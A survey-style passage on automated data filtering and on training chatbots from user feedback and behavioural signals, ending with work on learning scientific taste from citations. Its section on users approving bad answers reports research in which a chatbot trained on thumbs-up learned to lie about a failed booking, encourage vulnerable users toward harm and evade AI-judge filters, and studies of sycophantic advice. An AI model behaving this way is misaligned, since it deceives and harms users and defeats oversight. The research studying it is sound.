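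Other teams have since applied the method to other languages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies it to German, using a newer Llama model to score 500,000 pages. The team reused an existing prompt for educational quality and wrote its own prompts to define coherence and information value.

For *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), researchers labelled only 50 Romanian texts by hand. They added 50 translated texts from FineWeb-Edu, with their existing scores, and used all 100 to choose the language model and prompt for labelling a larger set. Filters in at least three languages thus now use FineWeb-Edu's idea of educational quality, although few people helped define it.

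Whether this idea gives the best data depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares models trained on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu with models trained on the same amount of the DataComp-LM selection. FineWeb-Edu led to higher scores on the educational tests MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA. The DataComp-LM selection did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which test common sense. The SmolLM2 developers tried several mixtures and settled on 60 per cent FineWeb-Edu. To call that mixture the best, they had to weigh gains on one kind of test against losses on the other.

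Which dataset scores higher can change between experiments, even on the same test. In Li and colleagues' own experiment, with 280 billion training tokens, a model trained on their selection scored 50.8 per cent on MMLU and one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3 per cent. The two comparisons differed in the amount of training, and probably in other parts of the training setup.

### Learning the value of a text from its effect

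Classifiers like these give a page a high score if it resembles something that a person or a model has called good. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, instead measures how learning from a text affects a model. First, a small rating model scores each text in a batch. A formula of the same form as the choice model then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

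A language model then takes two learning steps in which texts with larger weights affect it more. The researchers measure its loss, or error in predicting the next token, on text it did not learn from. They use calculus to work backwards through the learning steps and find how a slightly higher score for each text would have changed this loss. They then adjust the rating model to give higher scores to texts that reduce the loss and lower scores to texts that increase it. After many rounds, the rating model can score new texts, and a developer can discard those with the lowest scores.

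The gains were large for messy data. For the Pile, a varied and lightly filtered collection, discarding 75 per cent of the text worked best. For C4, which had already been strictly cleaned, discarding 10 per cent worked best, but this brought only minor improvements on average, with losses on some tests. In the best case, a one-billion-parameter model needed 46.6 per cent less computation to match a model trained on unfiltered data. Training the rating model takes about 58 per cent of the computation for one such model, so even in that case it saves computation overall only after two training runs of this size, or one larger run.

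Calian and colleagues want people to specify what they want from training, not how to select the data for it. In these experiments, the held-out text came from the same collection as the training text, so the rating model learned which texts help a model learn that collection quickly. Many of the texts it rejected were obvious rubbish, such as garbled characters and scanning errors. But some were in languages other than English, and more than 97 per cent of the Pile is in English. The rating model would presumably have rated Romanian pages higher if the held-out text had been in Romanian. The method can learn how to reach a goal without anyone judging texts, but its user still sets that goal by choosing the held-out text.

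### Agents that write the filters

By 2026, researchers were also automating the design of filters. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used agents, language models that can write programs and act on the results. An agent writes a program to select 2.6 per cent of a large collection, a small model trains on a sample of that selection, and the agent receives the score before it writes the next program. Three commercial models wrote 1,200 programs in all.

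The collection was ClimbMix. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had already clustered, scored and reweighted its documents, and it was hard to improve on. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, switching from the FineWeb-Edu collection to ClimbMix had cut training time by about 27 per cent.

The agents' best programs led to lower loss than the human-designed filters at every model size tested. Picking documents from ClimbMix at random came much closer, within 0.2 per cent of the agents' best loss at all sizes, and at 1.3 billion parameters there was no clear difference. One of the agents' two winning programs picks a third of its documents at random, and the other picks half. Random picking may have done well partly because the held-out text also came from ClimbMix, which a random sample resembles closely.

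On CORE, the agents had the highest average at four of the five sizes, but these gains were not statistically significant. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper, but the abstract reports an improvement without the caveat.

A classifier using the same reference texts that had won in 2024 did worse than random picking here, with a CORE score of 24.7 against 26.1 at the largest size. These texts had helped find good pages in a raw web crawl but were a poor guide to a collection that was already well filtered. Whoever runs a filter therefore has to check that it still helps, although a program could also do this by comparing the filter with random picking.

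### Small sets for post-training

The case for having people choose the data seems stronger in post-training, where a person can read the whole dataset. Two projects from 2023 are usually cited. LIMA tuned a language model on about 1,000 examples, and Meta tuned its image generator Emu on a few thousand pictures. The reasoning is that a small dataset can be enough because a pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs and only has to learn which kinds of output people want.

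Success with a small hand-picked set shows that a large one was unnecessary, but not that people had to do the picking. To test whether they did, researchers would need to train the same model on two other sets of the same size from the same material, one picked by a program and one picked at random.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, tested the automatic half of this comparison on a model that answers questions about images. Each method could select 10,000 of 665,000 training examples. Agents could make ten attempts and saw their scores on eight benchmarks after each one.

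| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 at random, average of ten runs | 31.9 |
| 10,000 at random, best of ten runs | 32.5 |
| 10,000 selected by LESS, a published method | 33.6 |
| 10,000 selected by the best agent, best of ten attempts | 33.7 |
| 100,000 at random | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 |

A random 10,000 examples, 1.5 per cent of the total, gave 37 per cent of the improvement that came from using all of them, so a small set can work fairly well even when it is chosen at random. Selection still helped, since the agent's 10,000 examples improved results about as much as 100,000 random ones.

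The agent's score is the average of its best attempts from three sessions, measured on the benchmarks that guided the search. The best of ten random runs is therefore a fairer comparison than their average, and using it reduces the agent's lead from 1.8 points to 1.2. LESS, a method designed by people, scored almost the same as the agent. LESS estimates how much each example would help with the target tests, and its selection took about as much computation as the agent's ten attempts.

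Kang and colleagues emphasise a higher score of 34.9, from the best session in which the agent had to adapt a published method at every attempt. Sessions under this rule averaged 34.0, and the worst reached 32.6. The best selection favoured examples on which the model made large errors, but left out those with the very largest errors because those examples were probably faulty. Without the rule, agents mostly changed how many examples they took from each source. Agents could run the experiments by themselves, but their best result depended on published ideas and an instruction to use them.

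No one picked examples by hand in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether a careful reader would have done better than the agent. Its benchmarks also don't measure how good pictures look, which is what Emu was meant to improve.

### How one group's ratings spread through a filter

Many image datasets are selected using an automatic measure of beauty. In 2022, LAION, a non-profit that publishes data for training AI, released the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images from a collection of 5.86 billion, keeping only those with English captions and a score of at least 4.5. The first versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion learned from this selection. Researchers also use the predictor to grade generated images, so the same measure can affect both what a model learns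 and whether its output is considered good.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the ratings came from. About 60 per cent of the predictor's training images came from an English-language photography contest site, with an average of 210 votes each. Another 34 per cent were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87 per cent of the ratings. Eighteen more enthusiasts rated the remaining images. The contest votes are a community trace because photographers cast them to choose winners, while the enthusiasts' ratings are explicit curation.

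LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, decided how to combine these sources. He included each dataset once because that suited his "subjective taste", and he chose the predictor's design by looking at the results. The predictor was trained on each image's average rating, regardless of how many people had voted. The AI-generated pictures had only 1.2 ratings each on average, so one enthusiast's rating of such a picture counted about as much as 175 photographers' votes.

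Averaging also hid disagreement. The researchers who first collected the contest votes found that unconventional photographs tended to divide voters. A picture that half the voters rate 9 and half rate 1 averages 5, the same as one that everyone finds mediocre.

Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. In WikiArt, a collection of mostly modern Western paintings, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of French city scenes, passed the threshold, compared with one of Pablo Picasso's 762 works.

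In LAION's own dataset, images whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to pass the threshold, and images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely.

Some of the museum results may reflect the type of object more than its culture. Only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects passed, and Taylor and colleagues note that the predictor favours flat, realistic images. They conclude that the predictor was designed to the taste of one man, its founder. The ratings came from more people, mainly AI enthusiasts and photographers who used the site between 2002 and 2012, but he decided how much each group counted. It is hard to tell how much this still affects new image generators, because developers now disclose less about their training data.

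### Who chooses what the filters aim at

Even if a classifier can select better pretraining data than human ratings would suggest, these filters still depended on human taste, because people chose what each one should aim for. Someone thought of using forum explanations as reference texts, and the choice of reference texts changed CORE by up to 6 points. People also decided that web pages should be educational, that the Pile was worth learning, and that photographers' votes should train a measure of beauty.

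A defender of automation can reply that these choices are few and that programs might learn them too. Li and colleagues chose forum explanations over Wikipedia by trying both and keeping the texts that led to the better score, which a program could have done. Agents already search through filters in this way, and the Romanian team needed only 100 labelled texts to choose its AI judge. On this view, people still make these choices only because experiments used to be expensive.

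The reply works for reference texts. But a program that learns a choice needs a score to learn from, and someone has to choose that score. When Meng and colleagues ran separate searches for low loss and for high CORE, they got different programs, and the searches could not show which goal was better. A developer could choose between the two scores by checking which one better predicts a third, but would then have to justify the third. Eventually, people have to accept a measure because they think it captures what they want.

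People may also choose measures for convenience. Li and colleagues picked the 22 CORE tasks because they give steady results even with small models. They attribute their models' weakness in code and mathematics to having focused on language understanding. The CORE tasks cover common sense, reading comprehension and world knowledge, so a high score is no evidence that a model writes better poems. Someone would have to judge the poems, or find another measure of their quality, to learn which training data produces better ones, so the experiments support automation least for work that depends on taste.

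With fewer choices, each one also has more influence. A bad label on one web page does almost no harm, but Schuhmann's decision about how to combine three datasets affected the selection of more than a billion images. Kang and colleagues warn that agents may remove underrepresented examples or optimize too narrowly for their benchmarks. They recommend that people or programs review the resulting datasets with tests the agents did not use during the search, which requires some idea of what a good dataset contains.

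Usage data could supply the score these methods need. A developer could train a rating model like DataRater to reduce the loss on answers users kept, or show an agent how often users complained after each attempt. Nobody would have to label examples or write a benchmark, though the developer would still choose what counts as success.

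## Experiments that train chatbots on how users respond

Chatbot users often explain what is wrong with an answer. Someone who replies "I meant the river bank, not the kind with money" shows that the answer failed and how to fix it, without being asked for a rating. Several research groups have turned such replies into training data and tested whether models learn from them.

Much of this work uses two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains over a million conversations with OpenAI's models, which people could use for free if they let researchers share the logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. WildChat is closer to everyday use, because people go to Chatbot Arena to evaluate models.

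### Finding feedback in chat logs

The logs do not mark which messages are feedback, so researchers have a language model read each conversation and sort the user's messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi use one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction. A dissatisfied user may rephrase the request, point out an error and correct it, point out an error without correcting it, or ask for something that was missing. Every other message, such as a question on a new topic, counts as ordinary conversation.

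Estimates of how common feedback is depend on these definitions. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in just over 100 conversations by hand. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25, though these conversations came from an earlier study of feedback and may contain more of it than usual. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort messages from WildChat and found much less feedback. About 45 per cent of messages after the first contained praise, a complaint or a repeated request, and the rest were new requests. They counted a heavily reworded request as new, whereas Liu and colleagues treated rewording as a sign of dissatisfaction. Both groups found that praise is rare, and Jin and colleagues put it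 at 1.25 per cent of all user messages.

Automatic sorting also makes many mistakes, which carry over into any training set built from it. Two researchers on Liu's team independently labelled some of the same conversations and reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.) The smaller model GPT-4o-mini did much worse. By the researchers' labels, only 61 per cent of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36 per cent of the messages that did.

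The simplest way to use the sorted messages is to reinforce answers that drew praise and discourage answers that drew complaints. To test whether rewarding praised answers is safe, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 requests that had led to praise from each collection and compared them with 1,000 random requests from the same collection. An automatic tool rated the requests that led to praise as slightly more toxic in both collections. The researchers then read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for going along with an inappropriate request.

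The quality of the requests followed a less consistent pattern. Liu and colleagues scored each request on seven criteria, such as how specific it was. In LMSYS, requests that led to praise averaged 0.18, against 0.31 for random ones. In many of these, the user was trying to make a model break its rules and praised it as encouragement. But in WildChat, requests that led to praise had the highest average, at 0.33 against 0.31. They also scored 0.55 for creativity, against 0.24 for random requests, so people may be more likely to praise a story than a correct fact. The comparison covered only the requests, so it doesn't show whether the stories users praised were good.

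### Training on complaints

Since praise looked unreliable, Liu and colleagues focused on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests where the user had complained about the first answer. In one version it saw the old answer and the complaint, and in the other it saw only the request. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations with the new answers. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to randomly chosen requests.

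GPT-4 graded the results on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up. WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users, and the researchers used 500 of them. The table gives the scores for training data from WildChat.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
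| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers written without seeing the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written to satisfy the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since it improved greatly even with random requests. The complaints helped both models further on the short questions but made both worse on the long ones, where Vicuna fell below its starting point. With LMSYS data, the complaints helped Vicuna but not Mistral on the short questions, and again hurt both on the long ones.

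A likely reason is that the models learned to give the repaired answer before anyone had complained. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) mentions a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model trained on the repaired answer learns to offer vegan recipes to people who ask for pasta. Guessing at unstated wishes may help with a short, vague question, but requests in WildBench usually spell out what the user wants. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess may have made the models follow clear instructions less closely. They also consider a simpler explanation, that this kind of training helps only with easier tasks.

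Reinforcing praised answers and discouraging the others worked even less well. Vicuna's score hardly changed on the short questions, and on the long ones it fell to 24.3 with WildChat data and 21.3 with LMSYS data. Mistral improved, but much less than it did with new answers from GPT-4o-mini.

Jin and colleagues had more success with WildChat, using a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. A version of their paper, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They started with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had a language model summarise each user's past conversations as a "persona", a short description of what that user tends to want. If someone often asks for vegan food, the persona can include that, so the model can suggest vegan recipes to that person without suggesting them to everyone.

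The method has two variants. In the rewriting variant, the model revises an answer to address the user's complaint, and preference training then teaches it to favour the revision over the original for a user with the same persona. The reward variant also uses requests that drew no complaint. The model writes 64 answers, an existing reward model scores them taking the user's persona into account, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair.

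To test the models, Jin and colleagues held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 judged each model's answers against the ones ChatGPT had originally given. These are the percentages of comparisons each model won when it had the user's persona.

| Training | Fit with the user's persona | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 31.3 |
| Rewrites made without seeing the complaint | 54.6 | 47.3 |
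| Rewriting variant | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Reward model without the persona | 54.2 | 48.4 |
| Reward variant | 62.3 | 52.5 |

The model achieved about two thirds of the rewriting variant's overall improvement when it rewrote its answers without seeing any complaint. Seeing complaints added nearly 8 points and helped most with fitting the answer to the user. On AlpacaEval, a general test not tailored to particular users, the reward variant won 77.9 per cent of comparisons and the version without personas 77.0 per cent. Ten people judged 50 exchanges each and preferred the two variants to the untrained model about 73 per cent of the time, but they did not compare either variant with the versions that ignored user feedback.

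The rewriting variant also depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard every rewrite that scored lower than the original answer, and a second filter to remove other poor data. With filtering, the gains were 23.4 points on the test with real users' conversations and 17.7 on general tests. Without it, they were 2.5 and 3.3, and the model also learned from messages in which users were unclear, contradicted themselves or asked for harmful things. The experiment is good evidence that complaints can add to the information about quality that a reward model provides, but it gives no reason to think that a developer could do without the reward model.

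To avoid training on OpenAI's output, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from Llama. The complaints in their training set were therefore about answers that had been removed. A company with its own logs could keep the original answers and might get more from the method. It would also have many more users, which seems to help. Training on conversations with 1,268 users gave better results than the same amount of data from 10 users.

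A separate test on mathematics can be hard to classify as learning from users. The researchers took 10,000 faulty solutions and simulated a user who says which step looks wrong without giving the right answer. After training on the resulting corrections, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. But the simulated user knew where the mistakes were because people had earlier marked each step as right or wrong for a research dataset. That labelling was explicit curation, and real users would have to find the mistakes themselves.

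More recent work reports progress on long requests too. In *IEvoAgent*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) used LMSYS and WildChat to estimate how users tend to react to different kinds of answer. Their system beat open-source rivals on several tests, including WildBench. It learns from the expected reactions in training and also adjusts its own instructions during a conversation, so training may not account for all of the gain.

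### Errors that AI judges miss

All these experiments used AI models to assess whether the answers had improved. Liu and colleagues, for example, also had a reward model directly compare answers written to satisfy the user's complaint with answers written without it. On LMSYS, the answers written to satisfy the complaint won only 48 per cent of the time even when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19 per cent when it was given only the original request. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the feedback was often unhelpful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback was useful and that the automatic comparison failed to detect the benefit.

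To test this, the researchers created errors that they knew how to repair. They started with o3's answers to 500 difficult requests, many of them about software or mathematics. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant one of four kinds of error in each copy of an answer. It swapped cause and effect, left out an essential detail, replaced a name or number with a wrong one, or reversed a piece of logic. In one case, leaving out a detail turned an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database into an instruction to delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote brief complaints like those a hurried user might type.

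Gemini 3 Flash itself and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received a description of the correct repair and checked whether each new answer contained it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations, with the checking model assessing whether each new answer did what the user had wanted.

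| Errors or complaints resolved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Elsewhere in the same paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the smaller model's scores on planted errors as 49.2 and 80.8 per cent, a gain of 32 points instead of 35. Either way, feedback helped the smaller model far more than the larger one, which could already repair most of the errors without it. If models keep getting better at finding their own mistakes, complaints about ordinary errors may become less valuable, and developers will learn most from complaints about the hardest errors.

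Even vague complaints helped the models repair planted errors. The smaller model repaired 49 per cent with no complaint, 60 per cent when the complaint said only that the answer was wrong, 66 per cent when it named the problem, and 81 per cent when it gave the solution. The larger model's rates in the same four conditions were 86, 90, 93 and 96 per cent. So a product user who types "nope" and leaves still gives the developer useful information.

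Don-Yehiya and colleagues next had Gemini 3.1 Pro act as an ordinary AI judge, which saw the request and the two new answers but not the complaint. On real conversations it preferred the answers written without feedback by 55 to 33 per cent for the larger model and 52 to 35 per cent for the smaller, with the rest tied. This could be reasonable when both answers had dealt with the problem, so the researchers looked at the cases where only the answer written with feedback had dealt with it. The judge should always have preferred that answer, but it did so in just 34 per cent of real cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller. On planted errors the figures were 55 and 81 per cent.

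The judge could recognise the errors when nothing else differed, picking the original answer over a copy with only the planted error at least 96 per cent of the time. The new answers differed in many other ways, because a model told only to improve an answer often tidies its wording and layout. Feedback led to more changes of substance, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge gave too much weight to style.

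They also found that a model is worse at judging answers when it needs help to correct the error involved. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of answers from the smaller model, only one of which was correct. It chose the correct answer in 88 per cent of cases when it had been able to repair the same error by itself, and in 72 per cent when it had needed a complaint to do so. If this holds generally, an AI judge is least reliable about the mistakes that models of its own kind fail to detect. A filter like the one Jin and colleagues used, which keeps a rewrite only if a reward model rates it highly enough, might therefore discard some of the most useful corrections.

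The judge's blind spot mattered less in a smaller trial with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where the judge chose correctly 95 per cent of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think judges do well when they are much more capable than the model that wrote the answers. Developers of the most advanced models have no judge more capable than their own models, so the problem is more serious for them than for people training small models.

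The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the evidence from planted errors. Asking whether an answer satisfies a complaint favours the model that was given the complaint. The checker also often disagreed with a human annotator about whether a real complaint had been met (kappa was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The figures of 34 and 54 per cent rest on these checks, so some of the mistakes attributed to the judge may have been the checker's. The 55 per cent for the larger model on planted errors is a sounder estimate of the blind spot.

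The researchers also did not train any model on the feedback. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but it might not, because a correction that helps one user can be wrong for another with the same question, as the vegan recipe shows. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove such personal feedback beforehand, and it classified only 47.9 per cent of complaints as applying to everyone. A human annotator agreed with 86 per cent of its decisions in a sample.

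Paid raters might not do better than the AI judge at this task. In a small trial, annotators found the long, specialised answers very hard to compare, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues decided against checking the judge's choices by hand. A rater who only reads the faulty code may miss an error that a programmer would discover by running it. For errors like these, users can know more about an answer's quality than the raters a developer could hire.

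### Preferences between acceptable answers

Correcting an error does not require taste, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues deliberately left taste out of their main results. Their filter removed remarks such as "make it shorter" or "I don't like your tone" as personal. They also planted errors in answers to creative requests, but when they checked 32 of these errors, 13 had not made the answer wrong. Swapping cause and effect ruins an explanation of inflation but may not ruin a story. Including creative writing made the benefit of feedback look larger, with the bigger model going from 77 to 97 per cent, but that figure means little because so many of the planted errors were doubtful.

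The personas that Jin and colleagues extracted come closer to describing users' tastes. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 60 per cent seemed to prefer expert-level answers and 24 per cent seemed to prefer answers for beginners. Half wanted full answers with background, and 36 per cent wanted concise ones. With personas, one model can serve users with different preferences. But an AI judge decided whether the answers suited each persona, and it had worked out the persona from the same conversation history. The users never saw the new answers, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred them.

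Chang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and had them question chatbots about subjects they had heard of but did not know well. In about half the tasks, the worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better. After removing workers whose eye tracking or written summaries were poor, the researchers had data on 1,336 questions from 59 people.

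The answers came from capable models and seldom contained errors that these readers would notice, so the readers' choices were hard to predict from the text. On 695 comparisons, reward models that used only the text were right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model that used mouse and eye movements was right 64 per cent of the time. Readers spent longer on the answer they preferred and read further into it. For long answers, mouse movements were more informative than eye movements because readers had to move the mouse to scroll. Almost everyone who reads on a computer moves a mouse, so this data can also be collected from most users who never react to an answer.

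The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices they later tested on, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without this selection, accuracy was 61 per cent.

They then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the models' answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the average grade by 0.12, and training on predictions that used mouse movements but not eye movements raised it by 0.35. Training on the choices that the workers stated raised it by only 0.11. This comparison favours the mouse-based predictions, because the training procedure could give more weight to confident predictions, whereas the stated choices came without a measure of confidence.

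This is some of the most direct evidence that behaviour shows what people like when no answer is plainly wrong. But the researchers needed the workers' stated choices to learn which movements indicate liking. The workers also knew they would have to choose, so they may have read more carefully than people do at home. The researchers' reward model cannot score an answer until somebody has read it, so a developer would have to show users every new batch of answers. Chang and colleagues also warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's movements without consent.

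The experiment also measured what the workers liked, which is not the same as what a knowledgeable judge would value. The workers were choosing between explanations of subjects that were new to them, and could easily have preferred a pleasant answer to a more accurate one. The experiment therefore did not measure taste, if taste is a skill. No study described here tests whether ordinary users' reactions can teach a model to write a better poem.

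### When users approve of bad answers

Complaints can correct only the faults that users notice and mind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what happens when users reward an answer that harms them. The researchers used language models to play the users, so they could train a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over many rounds without exposing anyone to harm. In each round, the simulated users gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made it more likely to give the answers they liked.

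In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, people who were tempted to take drugs or steal gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with extreme political views. The model had already had safety training and rarely behaved this way at first, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

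Most people would not reward a chatbot for such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who did. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who sampled conversations at random would see good behaviour in nearly all of them. The chatbot could tell the two groups apart because the researchers' descriptions of users included clues, such as that a person was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Real users may give fewer clues in a single message, though a long conversation history could contain many.

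The obvious remedies were only partly effective. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although the model did better on safety tests. Filtering out problematic conversations with AI judges worked better in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation that the judges missed. The manipulative models often did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Filtering therefore makes usage data safer only to the extent that the filter detects the harm.

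These experiments used a small model from 2024, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. In one setting, users report a good experience after doing something harmful, and the researchers describe this feedback as unrealistic. The results show that this kind of training can produce manipulation when some users reward it, but the experiments did not measure how many real users do. The concern became less hypothetical in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

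Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how real people rate flattering advice. They first tested 11 chatbots in public use on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the writer described a personal conflict and other readers voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the chatbots told the writer that they were not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

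They then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read a conflict of this kind and an answer that either supported the person's behaviour or did not. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They did not know that the researchers had instructed it either to support them or not to. The table shows how ratings differed after supportive answers.

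| | Reading about a conflict | Discussing one's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, and they measured people's intentions rather than their behaviour. But a developer who used such ratings as a reward would reinforce the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

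Hiring raters would not automatically solve this. The participants gave their ratings on request, as paid raters do, and those who read about a stranger's conflict favoured the supportive answers by the same 9 per cent as those who discussed their own. But those who read about a stranger had been imagining themselves in that person's place. A developer could instead give raters instructions that ordinary users don't receive, such as to consider everyone involved or to judge whether the advice would help the friendship in a year's time.

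A program can check whether a booking failed, but it can't check whether personal advice is bad in the same way. Cheng and colleagues point out that such questions have no established right answer, and that the human verdicts they used probably reflect American norms. Calling the supportive answers worse means giving the other person's interests, or the user's later relationships, more weight than the user's immediate satisfaction. Return visits would not settle which matters more, because participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that supported them. The usage log also leaves out the friend on the other side of the quarrel, who may suffer much of the harm.

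## Experiments that learn taste from citations and other public records

If taste is a skill, a developer would do better to learn it from people who have it than from users in general. The philosopher David Hume gave the classic description of such people in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), reprinted in *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*. He argued that some critics are better judges than others, against sceptics who held that every feeling about a work is right because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. He held that a true judge has a delicate taste, practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice and good sense, and that the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste.

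Hume's critics object that his standard of taste is circular, since it is hard to tell who has a delicate taste without already knowing which works are good. A developer has a similar problem when choosing whose verdicts an AI system should learn from.

*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* points out that Hume named a second standard, the general rules of art. Developers can likewise write rules in a rubric, or train a model on the records a community leaves, such as citations, links or upvotes, which may capture something like a joint verdict.

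### Votes and links as filters

In 2019, OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the training text for GPT-2, an early language model. It collected the web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). Researchers later turned Reddit votes into preference data. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, of two replies to a post, the preferred one is the reply with more points, provided it was posted later, because an earlier reply has more time to collect votes.

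Anyone with an account can vote on Reddit, and filters based on these votes have had mixed results. In filtering experiments by Li and colleagues, the best set of reference texts included highly scored Reddit explanations, but the worst set was OpenWebText2, which follows the method used to collect GPT-2's training data. Ranking pages by links did not help.

Citations should be closer to Hume's idea, because people who cite a paper usually know the subject. But a citation count also includes citations made out of habit or to criticise the paper.

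### Predicting which paper gets more citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. The paper was released in March 2026, and the figures here come from a later revision. They started with 2.1 million papers published on the online archive arXiv by the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30 per cent of its own count. For example, a paper with 30 citations could be paired with one that had 21, but not 25. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.

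They then trained language models to predict which paper in a pair had more citations. The model reads both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks one, and reinforcement learning rewards it for a correct answer. The citation counts determine the correct answer, so nobody had to label the pairs.

The test pairs were more clear-cut. For papers up to 2024, the more cited paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. Each model judged every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times, so a model that always named the first paper would score zero and one that guessed at random each time would score 25 per cent. These are the results for the judge built on a 30-billion-parameter model.

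| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at the conference ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology papers from another archive | 65.0% | 70.6% |

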